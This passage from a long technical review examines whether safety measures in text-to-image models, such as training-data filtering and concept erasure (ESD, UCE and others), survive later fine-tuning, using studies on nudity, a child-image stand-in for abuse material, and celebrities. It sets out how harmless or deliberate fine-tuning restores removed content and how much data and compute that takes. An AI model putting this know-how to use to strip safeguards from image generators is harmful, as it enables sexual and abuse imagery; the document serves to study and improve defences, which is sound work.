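The fully filtered ("0%") model may have trained on some unsafe images, because "0%" means only that LlavaGuard flagged none. Three other classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard on only 62% to 70% of a sample of the training images. Their unsafe rates for the fully filtered model's output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But with all four classifiers, the fully filtered model had the lowest rate of the full-size models, and the rate rose with the share of unsafe training images.

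Chance also affected the results. The researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five sets of pictures from every trained copy. The filtered model's rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, while the unfiltered model's rate averaged 21.8%. In each model's published grid of 25 values, the first row and first column contain the same five numbers, so some values may have been copied. The average difference is still close to the original result of four points.

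Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9 on FID, an automatic measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (lower is better). But this filter removed only 1.2% of the images. When Stability AI applied a strict threshold to web data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the filter removed enough harmless pictures of people to make the model worse at drawing them.

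### The part played by the text encoder

Friedrich and colleagues attributed much of the filtered model's remaining 16.6% to its text encoder, T5-Gemma, which had learned the meaning of unsafe words from other data. To test this, they trained the model again with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to disregard unsafe meanings.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered data | Unsafe output, original data |
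|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The choice of encoder had a larger effect than the filter. With SafeCLIP, a model trained on the original data produced fewer unsafe pictures than a model trained on filtered data with T5-Gemma. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe pictures by about four percentage points with each encoder, so SafeCLIP with filtered data worked best. Making the model three times larger changed little, and the larger model's rate was 16.3% with T5-Gemma and filtered data.

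However, an encoder does not supply visual features, so the network must have learned to draw nudes from unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed or from harmless images. The drop to 9.6% with SafeCLIP suggests that the network could draw some unsafe things but stopped producing them when the encoder no longer distinguished the words for them.

This protection may not last once the weights are public. SafeCLIP has the same basic design as CLIP, so a user might be able to replace it with the ordinary CLIP encoder, or fine-tune it along with the rest of the model. Friedrich and colleagues tested neither option, but they pointed out that a developer has to choose a safer encoder before training begins because replacing it later is difficult.

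### Fine-tuning on harmless images

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the benefits of filtering last by fine-tuning seven of their models on Alchemist, a public collection of attractive captioned pictures. They used about 3,100 images that none of the four classifiers flagged as unsafe. Unsafe output increased in every model. In the fully filtered model, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which was higher than any of the 25 measurements made before fine-tuning.

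The model trained on the original mix rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, so its gap with the filtered model shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The remaining gap is smaller than the usual variation between copies of the filtered model, and the researchers fine-tuned only one copy of each model. The filtered model kept more of its advantage over the full-size model with 9.6% unsafe training images, which rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. Friedrich and colleagues reported that fine-tuning did not change the ranking of the models, which is true of the four full-size models. However, the model trained on only 100,000 images went from fourth-highest to highest, at 33.1%.

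The fine-tuning used a small set of pictures but ran for 20,000 steps, a fifth as many as the original training, and went over each picture about 1,650 times. Each run took about 34 GPU-hours. A few minutes of fine-tuning, as in DreamBooth, might have much less effect.

The researchers suggested that fine-tuning on attractive pictures raised the measured unsafe rate by making the model more capable and its output more realistic. A base model might already attempt a nude when prompted but draw it too poorly for a classifier to recognize, so better drawing would reveal an ability that the earlier test had missed. Fine-tuning may also have helped the model follow prompts, much as further training helped Park and colleagues' models use abilities they already had.

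In either case, the unsafe content came from what the model had learned before fine-tuning, as expected if filtering had left much of the ability in place. The result does not establish this for nudity, because the rates after fine-tuning are reported only for all nine categories combined. Before fine-tuning, violence was the largest category in the filtered model's output, at 5.0% of all pictures compared with 2.7% for nudity, so more realistic violence could account for much of the increase.

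The training data also limit the comparison with other filtered models. All the original images came from other generators, whose developers may have filtered their own data. A model may also learn less about bodies from such images than from web photographs. Only LlavaGuard classified the output after fine-tuning, so some of the increase could reflect how it responds to more polished pictures.

Friedrich and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models on sexual images, and left deliberately unsafe fine-tuning to future work. The trained models are available to researchers on request, so others could run that experiment.

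## Experiments that remove a concept from the data and then add it back

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models only on harmless pictures. Creţu and colleagues also tried to undo the filtering. They removed images of children from the training data, trained a model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on some of the removed images. They wanted to know whether such a filter would stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material. They filtered out children rather than sexually explicit conduct because age is easier to define. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the illegal material.

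### Filtering the two datasets

The researchers used two public collections of captioned web images. CC3M has 2.3 million images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million images, each containing a human face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on only those that passed the filter. The two models had the same initial weights and received their data in the same order, so any difference between them should come from the filter. Like most developers, the researchers trained only the U-Net from scratch.

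The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children on hand-labelled pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in the CC3M sample, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. On LAION-Face, the most accurate method found 92.4%, but it relied on paid online services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The researchers therefore used the CC3M detector on both collections, although it found only 87.3% of the pictures of children in LAION-Face. Labelling LAION-Face this way took eight GPUs nine days, more than three times the computing needed to train a model on it, which took four GPUs five days.

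The researchers estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the images left after filtering. The filtered models were therefore still trained on many pictures of children. Fine-tuning them tests how easily a person can strengthen a partly learned concept, but it does not show what happens when the concept is absent.

Better detectors would leave fewer pictures of children in the training data, but they would have to improve a lot to stop a model from learning what children look like. In a web collection of 2.3 billion images, 7% of which show children, a detector that finds 93.9% of the pictures of children would miss nearly 10 million. If 500 pictures were enough for a model to learn what children look like, as Verma and colleagues' estimates suggest for one person's face, the detector would have to miss fewer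 than about one in 320,000 to prevent it.

Filtering also affected other concepts. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the faces in playground pictures belong to children. The filtered CC3M model did not get worse at playgrounds, since more than half of CC3M's images contain no people. On both collections, the filtered models drew noticeably older women for the prompt "mother". A detector with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems on LAION-Face but created new ones on CC3M. A standard automatic measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss these effects.

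### How the researchers measured difficulty

Creţu and colleagues described misuse as a game, an approach borrowed from cryptography. The player may first fine-tune the model, then picks a prompt and some starting noise and generates a picture. The player wins if the picture has the properties they wanted, such as high quality, looking like a photograph, or resembling a particular person. No player could win against a perfectly secure model, but nobody can test every prompt and every way of adapting a model, so the researchers measured how long particular players take to win.

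Their measure, Q, is the number of pictures that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. With a success rate of r per picture, it is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Suppose that 23% of a model's pictures succeed. The chance that 11 pictures all fail is 0.77¹¹, or 5.6%, so the chance of at least one success is 94.4%. A 12th picture raises that to 95.7%, so Q is 12.

To find r, the researchers asked people recruited online to rate from −3 to 3 how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A rating of 1 or more counted as a success. The raters sometimes disagreed, even about this simple combination.

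Q barely distinguishes between models that succeed often, since it equals 2 for any success rate from about 78% to just under 95%. A low Q means that a player needs only a handful of pictures, so the defence has clearly failed. A high Q is weaker evidence that a defence works, because a determined offender may have plenty of time and may share the cost of computing with others.

When a model has open weights, the player can fine-tune it first, so Q is only part of the effort. Creţu and colleagues therefore want fine-tuning to take about as much effort as training from scratch. Otherwise the player can fine-tune the model once with little effort and then generate as many pictures as they like.

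### Results before and after fine-tuning

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated pictures of children left by the filter | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Q for the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Increase in apparent age due to filtering | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
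| Increase in apparent age that remained after fine-tuning | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

After filtering, a person who only wrote prompts still needed no more than 12 attempts to generate the target. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the German research centre CISPA, reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts, which suggests that an unfiltered model needed about two. Creţu said in the article that filtering made such pictures harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

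The researchers then fine-tuned each filtered model with LoRA on 1,000 pictures of children from the same collection. The filter had removed an estimated 151,000 pictures of children from CC3M and 3.6 million from LAION-Face, so the models got back less than 1% of what was removed. This brought Q back to the unfiltered level on LAION-Face and to within one attempt of it on CC3M. The researchers did not choose pictures that showed glasses, since both models had already learned about glasses from other images. The models combined the two concepts themselves, as the experiments on simple shapes would suggest.

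Fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one GPU. Training a model from scratch took about 20 GPU-days, roughly 1,800 times as long, though on a different type of GPU. Filtering therefore failed Creţu and colleagues' standard by a wide margin. Even if fine-tuning had taken as long as training from scratch, 20 GPU-days would be a weak barrier for a model this small.

Short fine-tuning on harmless images can also have a large effect. In a later run, Friedrich and colleagues found that 1,000 steps raised their filtered model's unsafe output as much as the original 20,000 steps had.

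#### What fine-tuning did not restore

Some effects of filtering remained after fine-tuning. People in the filtered models' pictures had looked more than seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures, and they still looked about three years older after fine-tuning. Q does not capture this difference because it counts anyone the raters took to be under 18. Creţu and colleagues consider the difference important, partly because some US states set higher penalties for material that shows younger children.

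Raters were also less confident about pictures from the fine-tuned models than about those from the unfiltered ones, by 0.9 points on CC3M and 0.4 on LAION-Face. Before fine-tuning, the gaps were 2.4 and 2.1 points. On CC3M, the fine-tuned model was also more likely to produce a doll or an artistic picture instead of a photograph. Fine-tuning thus restored recognizable examples more fully than it restored their range, which fits the idea that a narrow version of a concept comes back before a varied one. However, the researchers tried only one amount of fine-tuning, and more images or longer training might have closed the remaining gaps.

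The unfiltered model in this comparison was not fine-tuned. The experiment therefore tests whether someone can fine-tune a filtered model to match the unfiltered model as released. It doesn't show whether the filtered model would still lag behind if both were fine-tuned on the same 1,000 images. An offender could fine-tune an unfiltered model too, so filtering might still provide some protection that this experiment could not detect.

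#### Personalization

The researchers did make the fairer comparison for personalization. They taught filtered and unfiltered models the faces of three young actors who became famous after the training data was collected, then asked for pictures of each actor wearing glasses. Five team members judged the pictures because the researchers thought it unethical to show such pictures to outside raters without consent. Filtering did not significantly affect whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether the judges could recognize the actor.

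The test used only ten pictures per actor from each model, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But the result is unsurprising, because personalization needs only a general concept of people, which the filter had left in place.

### Adding a character the model could not draw

The filter missed so many pictures that these experiments could not show whether a model trained on perfectly filtered data would resist later fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues therefore simulated perfect filtering using Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 finished training before that date, so they treated it as a model whose filter had caught every picture of the character.

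The researchers prompted the model with the name of the character, Sprigatito, and with 20 written descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After they fine-tuned the U-Net on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, the model could draw it wearing glasses.

The name might have helped, since it contains "gatito", Spanish for "small cat", so the researchers repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. Fine-tuning the U-Net alone taught the model to draw the character and place it in a forest, but not to add glasses reliably. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures made with the scrambled name were correct, compared with 87 of 100 with the real name, according to one of the researchers. At either rate, a person would need two attempts for at least a 95% chance of success.

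An existing text encoder can therefore make a missing concept easier to use, but a person with open weights can also train the encoder. Sexual content is probably closer to the case with the real name, because the encoders that developers reuse were usually trained on text that includes sexual words. A developer who trained a new encoder on filtered data would remove that advantage, but in this test the researchers then only had to fine-tune one more part of the model.

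The test is good evidence that fine-tuning can easily add an ability the model never had, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to add a whole domain. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from billions of captioned images, which would have included cats and cartoon creatures, and Sprigatito looks much the same in every picture, unlike adult nudity. The test was also unusually favorable to fine-tuning because nobody had removed anything from the data. A real filter also removes related pictures, which leaves the model with less to build on.

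### How far "no protection" goes

Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models". The evidence supports this well for the concepts they tested, if the concern is a determined person who wants a few recognizable pictures. The conclusion is too broad for filtering in general, partly because a filter can still protect people who never fine-tune the model. The remaining differences in age and raters' confidence also suggest that some effects of filtering survive fine-tuning.

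The result is also hard to apply to sexual content. Children look similar enough to adults that a model trained on adults has already learned nearly everything it needs to draw them. Nudity includes anatomy that pictures of clothed people do not show, and sexual acts involve poses that are rare elsewhere, so a model might need more than 1,000 images to learn these well. However, children are a broad and varied category, and in that respect they are much more like sexual content than a single cartoon character is.

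The researchers acknowledge that their stand-in is simpler than the real material. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. But their pictures centred on faces and often did not show bodies, so the study did not test poses or pictures without a face. The researchers cannot check how well the stand-in matches the real material, because generating that material is illegal. A more complex stand-in might be closer, but the unfiltered model would first have to be able to draw it, which could require a larger training set. According to Koltermann, Creţu called for better stand-ins for testing models legally and ethically.

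On scale, the researchers reply that they needed only models that could draw recognizable children, since they were measuring the change caused by filtering. They expect a larger model to be easier to misuse, because the same filter would leave more pictures of children in a larger dataset and the model would be better at combining concepts. Their results fit this expectation, with a Q of 9 on LAION-Face, the larger dataset, and 12 on CC3M. However, LAION-Face also kept a larger share of children after filtering and consists entirely of pictures with faces, so its size may not be the reason. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. If the same is true here, a larger dataset with the same share of missed pictures might not make a model easier to misuse.

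The Sprigatito test uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a full-size model, so scale is a weaker objection to the study than the choice of concepts.

The study does not establish 1,000 and 200 images as minimums, because the researchers did not report trying smaller sets. A set of 100 pictures of children might have worked nearly as well, or might have failed. Without results for several set sizes, the study can show that a given amount of data is enough, but not how the result changes as more is added.

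### Removing a broad domain and restoring one part

Only a few other studies have filtered a concept out of an image model's training data and then added it back. In the closest one, Ren and colleagues removed art, a domain about as broad as sexual content. They removed it much more thoroughly than Creţu and colleagues removed images of children.

They also fine-tuned an unfiltered model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on the same styles and found the results about equal. The experiment with 1,000 images had no such comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.4 differed from their model in more than its exposure to art, so the match does not prove that filtering had no effect. It does show that a model first trained without art can roughly match an unfiltered model on one style when both receive the same fine-tuning.

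The photographs in the training data appear to have helped the model produce the new art. An earlier version of the study, *Art-Free Generative Models* (2024), used data attribution to estimate how much individual training images influenced that art, and traced it to photographs as well as paintings. A model fine-tuned to produce nudes may similarly draw on ordinary pictures of people.

No add-on restored art as a whole, so neither study shows how much training it takes to restore a broad domain after a thorough filter. Creţu and colleagues filtered a broad category but left thousands of examples in the data. Although the Sprigatito test simulated a perfect filter, it added back only one character. An experiment that addressed this gap for sexual content would remove nearly all nudity from the training data, fine-tune on increasingly large sets of adult images, and measure the variety of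 the output as well as its recognizability.

Cost is one obstacle to such experiments. *UNO*, which compares erased models with small generators retrained without a class, reports no results for the large image collection ImageNet-1K because training a suitable model from scratch was too expensive. But Creţu and colleagues trained each of their models in about 20 GPU-days, so a university laboratory should be able to run a small version of the missing experiment.

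## What fine-tuning does to erased models

If concept erasure only suppresses a model's ability to draw nudes, fine-tuning on pictures without nudity might bring it back. Since 2024 several groups have tested this, and others have designed erasure methods meant to survive fine-tuning.

### How ESD steers a model away from a concept

Most of these studies include Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At each step, the copy in training starts from random noise and, prompted with the name of the concept, c, removes some of the noise to give an unfinished latent z. The frozen copy then predicts the remaining noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the concept's name on the picture. ESD reverses that effect by training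 the other copy to predict

ε₀(z, t) − η [ε₀(z, t, c) − ε₀(z, t)]

when its prompt is c. Here ε₀ is the frozen copy's prediction, t the noise level and η the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". With η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and with η = 3 it is −0.7. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps, using one unfinished picture each time.

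ESD's formula follows from the goal of dividing the original probability of each image x by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the probability, according to the frozen copy, that x shows the concept. With η = 1, the probability of an image with a P(c|x) of 0.9 falls ninefold relative to that of an image with a P(c|x) of 0.1. Meeting this goal would make nudes rarer but not impossible.

ESD leaves the text encoder and the autoencoder unchanged. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, and the ESD-u version trains only the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it. In both versions, the training target covers only the model's response to the concept's name, so the network need not lose the shapes and textures that make up a nude.

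Closed-form edits such as UCE solve an equation for new cross-attention weights instead of training them. The new weights give the concept's name a neutral output and change the output for other words as little as possible. Pruning removes the weights that matter most to a concept, while SalUn and SHS find such weights and retrain them. Adversarially trained erasure, as in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), aims to make the erasure hold against prompts altered to bring the concept back, rather than against further training.

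### Nudity after fine-tuning on cartoons

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, December 2024) reports what happens when someone fine-tunes an erased model for a harmless purpose. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD, an earlier method by some of the same team that trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if it had no prompt. They then fine-tuned the erased models on one of three sets of cartoon-style pictures: a Pokémon set without people, a Naruto set with people, and a set of drawings near the line between safe and unsafe. They checked by hand that no picture openly showed exposed body parts.

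The researchers prompted each model with two sets of explicit prompts, I2P and "body", and used NudeNet to find exposed body parts. The table gives the average share of pictures in which it found any. "Full" and "LoRA" refer to how they trained each model.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After suggestive drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing erased | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
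| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

In the first row, the pictures that raised nudity in every erased model slightly reduced it in the original, so the erased models are very unlikely to have learned it from those pictures. Fine-tuning on the suggestive drawings had the largest effect. On one set of explicit prompts, it raised the fully trained ESD model's nudity rate from 24% to 71%, close to the original model's 77% after the same fine-tuning.

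The change also appeared in ordinary use. When prompts described people in harmless situations, 1% of the ESD model's pictures showed exposed body parts. After full fine-tuning on Naruto pictures, 11% did, compared with 12% for the original model fine-tuned on the same set. A person who wanted only a cartoon style would have lost nearly all the benefit of the erasure without knowing it.

The timing also suggests that the erased models never lost the ability to generate nudity. Kim and colleagues followed some runs for up to 10,000 steps and found that nudity returned early, before the models had picked up the cartoon style. When they varied the Pokémon set from 5 to 848 pictures, the larger sets produced more unsafe output over time, while the smaller ones caused an early rise that levelled off. They think the weights first move back toward their original state and then adapt to the new pictures.

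To test whether fine-tuning cancels the erasure, researchers trained a LoRA add-on on an erased model and subtracted it from the original model. This reduced nudity, which suggests that the add-on had learned to cancel the erasure. They also trained add-ons on five photographs of a pair of sneakers. When they attached the add-on trained on the erased model to the original model, 62% of the pictures were harmful, compared with 32% for an add-on trained on a model without the erasure.

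The effect was not always large. In a separate comparison using the Pokémon set, the researchers erased nudity by training all the weights and then fine-tuned with LoRA, and the share of pictures with exposed body parts rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. It rose from 0.7% to 5.8% when they used LoRA for both steps. Many people adapt image models with LoRA, so a developer who erases with full training may see less nudity return than the table suggests.

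Kim and colleagues found something similar in FLUX.1, a newer open model. The share of its pictures with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25% after 2,000 steps on the Pokémon set, which contained no signatures. After 1,500 steps it also drew more undressed people, but they published only examples of this, not a rate. FLUX.1's developers have not disclosed how they made it safe, so the model could have learned this content and then had it suppressed, or learned it from material that a filter missed.

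#### Keeping the erasure separate

Their proposed fix, Modular LoRA, stores the erasure as an add-on, ΔW_safe. Before fine-tuning, the developer detaches it and trains a second add-on, ΔW_ft, on the original weights W₀. The finished model uses both:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

The second add-on never trains alongside the erasure, so training doesn't push it to cancel the erasure. Averaged over the three picture sets, the ESD model's rate after fine-tuning was 6.1%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The SDD model's rate was 1.8%, compared with 29.1%. The models learned new subjects about as well as before.

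This method would suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It offers little protection for open-weight models, because anyone who follows the procedure needs the original, unerased model and can leave out the safety add-on. Kim and colleagues, whose own tests produced these results, call the method an intermediate solution.

### Celebrities, objects and violence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested more erasure methods on more kinds of concept, and called the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". Using Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object, the character Iron Man, or a group of unsafe themes (violence, self-harm, hate and harassment). They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on related pictures that did not show the erased concept, such as 250 pictures of ten other celebrities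 or 40 pictures of eight other things. They used LoRA except on models erased with UCE, where they trained all the weights. The table shows how often the models produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | no result |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
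| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Iron Man came back less often. The highest rate after fine-tuning was 37%, with EraseDiff, and UCE stayed at zero. Some of the high figures in the table also reflect poor erasure. SalUn, for example, had barely removed the objects or the unsafe themes before fine-tuning.

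Fine-tuning can quickly bring back erased concepts. MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training, erased ten celebrities, but 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough for them to start returning. ESD resisted fine-tuning as poorly on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on the older model, and its rate for unsafe themes rose from 15.5% to 78.0%.

UCE is the main exception. Suriyakumar and colleagues think its erasures survived fine-tuning because it ties a name directly to a broader idea, such as "a person", with a single calculated edit. But its stability on unsafe themes means little, because 64.9% of the pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning. UCE works best on concepts that depend on a particular word, such as a celebrity's name, and nudity can appear without any such word. Lu and colleagues also showed, by searching for word vectors, that UCE leaves concepts in the model, even if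 harmless fine-tuning does not revive them.

#### Why unrelated pictures can revive a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the cause in a simplified model that predicts noise with a single matrix. Let C be the set of directions that belong to the erased concept and S the set of directions in which the fine-tuning pictures push the weights. They show that the push into C is at least

2 √(1 − α) × √γ

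where α falls from 1 toward 0 as the training program adds noise, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. If each set consists of one direction, √γ is the cosine of the angle between them. At 80 degrees, close to a right angle, it is still 0.17. Pictures of other celebrities share faces, poses and lighting with those of the erased ones, so the angle is unlikely to be exactly 90 degrees. The researchers also show that a small push can cause a large change if the fine-tuning pictures vary little along the erased directions, because the training loss then barely resists it.

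The formula supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that some return is inevitable whenever S and C overlap at all. It defines γ by the direction in S that overlaps least with C, so if S contains even one direction unrelated to the concept, γ is zero and the formula no longer guarantees any return. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether the result extends to nonlinear models, which include every real image generator. The argument makes the experimental results easier to understand, but it does not predict how much of a concept will return.

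They also found that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else. This happened for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts, far less often than erased concepts returned when a prompt named them.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts in sequence and likewise found that erased content returned, even when the new training used general or unrelated prompts. They tested objects, styles, celebrities and sexual content. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a separate analysis of models' internal features, may explain why. It found that many erasure methods appear to work mainly by misaligning features with the final layer that classifies them. That analysis seems to apply to models that label pictures, but the misalignment resembles the broken link between words and shapes in an image generator.

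### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, tried to prepare a model for fine-tuning before its release. Their method adds a rehearsal to an ordinary erasure method. At each step, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the forbidden content. It then adjusts the released model so that this fine-tuning would work badly. For a small fine-tuning step of size τ, the quantity it minimizes is approximately

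−L_F + τ ‖∇L_F‖² + τζ ∇L_F · ∇L_R

L_F is the model's error on the forbidden pictures, and L_R is its error on harmless ones. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises an error fastest, and ζ sets how much the last term counts. The first term keeps the model bad at the forbidden pictures. The second shrinks the gradient, which slows relearning. The third makes the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a step that improves nudes makes related harmless pictures worse. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. For example, fine-tuning the model toward nudity should damage its ability to draw women, which it also needs to draw the nudes.

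They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several erasure methods, including RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on new word vectors that would otherwise bring the concept back. They fine-tuned each model for up to 300 steps on either harmless or sexual pictures, then measured nudity in the images it generated from I2P's nudity prompts. The original model scored 97.2%. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary erasure and the second is for the same method with meta-unlearning.

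| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After 300 harmless steps | After 300 deliberate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% / 0.0% | 14.8% / 4.2% | 53.5% / 38.0% |
| SDD | 1.4% / 0.0% | 18.3% / 7.7% | 53.5% / 35.2% |
| UCE | 16.9% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 4.2% | 57.7% / 43.0% |
| RECE | 4.9% / 4.2% | 7.7% / 5.6% | 22.5% / 15.5% |

Meta-unlearning did well against harmless fine-tuning, keeping every model in the table below 8%. However, the differences between the scores amount to only a few pictures. The scores are all multiples of about 0.7 points, which fits a test of 142 pictures, so 4.2% would be six pictures. The runs were also short, less than a third as long as those of Suriyakumar and colleagues.

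The method mainly delayed the return of nudity under deliberate fine-tuning. After 50 steps, the ordinary ESD model scored 23.2% and the protected one 4.2%. By 300 steps the protected model had reached 38.0%, a level the ordinary one passed between 100 and 200 steps. Someone who wanted nudity would therefore need perhaps twice as much training, which is a small obstacle when the whole run takes a few hundred steps. Both models' scores were still rising when the test ended.

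The self-destruction was also incomplete. After one step of deliberate fine-tuning, a protected model prompted with "woman" produced an image with no human features. Within 12 steps it was producing images of women again, though poor ones. As intended, fine-tuning on harmless data did not cause this damage. Before any fine-tuning, the protected models produced images about as good as those from ordinary erased models.

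Gao and colleagues attacked RECE with altered prompts, without training it further. The attacks succeeded 64.8% of the time, or 62.7% with meta-unlearning added, so RECE's low scores after deliberate fine-tuning don't show that it removed the concept.

In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues draw on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities when it learns new ones, to protect a model from malicious fine-tuning. They note that such fine-tuning can make a model unsafe whether its developer relied on erasure or on cleaning the data.

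*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResAlign, an erasure method that treats later fine-tuning as a separate optimization problem and accounts for it during erasure. Li and colleagues developed it after finding that leading methods lost most of their effect even when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless. They describe ResAlign as more resilient to such training.

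*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an attack that reversed the unlearning done by the best current methods based on fine-tuning. It also reports a new method, DiMUM, that withstood the attack better. The same team designed both the attack and DiMUM.

The evidence for meta-unlearning, ResAlign and DiMUM comes from the groups that invented them. ESD shows why outside tests matter. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights, but three other groups then found that harmless fine-tuning undid part or most of the erasure. Relearning is outside the scope of at least one new erasure method, TEA, published in August 2026.

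Erasure also remains weak against people who set out to reverse it. A September 2026 study tested deliberate relearning with access to the original model. The average nudity rate, by a strict measure, rose from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX.1-dev and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Why these results do not rank erasure against filtering

The cartoon experiments are good evidence that ESD and SDD suppress nudity without removing it. How much of an erased concept comes back depends on the method, the concept and the length of training, so a poor result for ESD does not show that every erasure would fail.

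None of these experiments applied the same fine-tuning to a model trained on filtered data. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model also became less safe after harmless fine-tuning, so the effect is not limited to erased models. However, they used a different base model and did not report nudity separately.

Erased models also produce less nudity before fine-tuning. On I2P, Kim and colleagues found exposed body parts in 28% of the original model's pictures and 7% of the fully trained ESD model's. Full fine-tuning on the three cartoon sets raised the ESD figure to about 17% on average, or 60% of the original model's rate. Gandikota and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.0, without any fine-tuning, produced about half as many such pictures as version 1.4. The two studies used NudeNet differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But an erased model that has lost much of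 its protection may still produce about as much nudity as a filtered model that has not been fine-tuned.

Deliberate fine-tuning is even harder to compare, because training an erased model on sexual images both restores erased content and adds new content, and the final nudity rate does not separate the two effects.

Every erased model is made from an unerased original. If that original is public, erasure offers no protection, because people can use the original instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most of these experiments, is already public. Developers who filter the data before the first training run avoid this problem because they never create an unfiltered version of the model.

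## Community fine-tunes of filtered base models: data and compute

A filtered model has no unfiltered original, so anyone who wants the missing content has to train it into the released model or find someone who already has. Community fine-tunes, which outsiders train and share, give an idea of how much data and compute this takes. Most of the figures come from the people who did the training.

### Adding people to GLIDE

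OpenAI's GLIDE is the clearest case of a released model trained without a whole domain of images. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters that could have made deepfakes much easier to produce. OpenAI instead released a version with 300 million parameters. To train it, the developers gathered several hundred million web images and filtered out pictures of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. They then tried to get around the filter with adversarial prompts, but never got a recognizable picture of a human.

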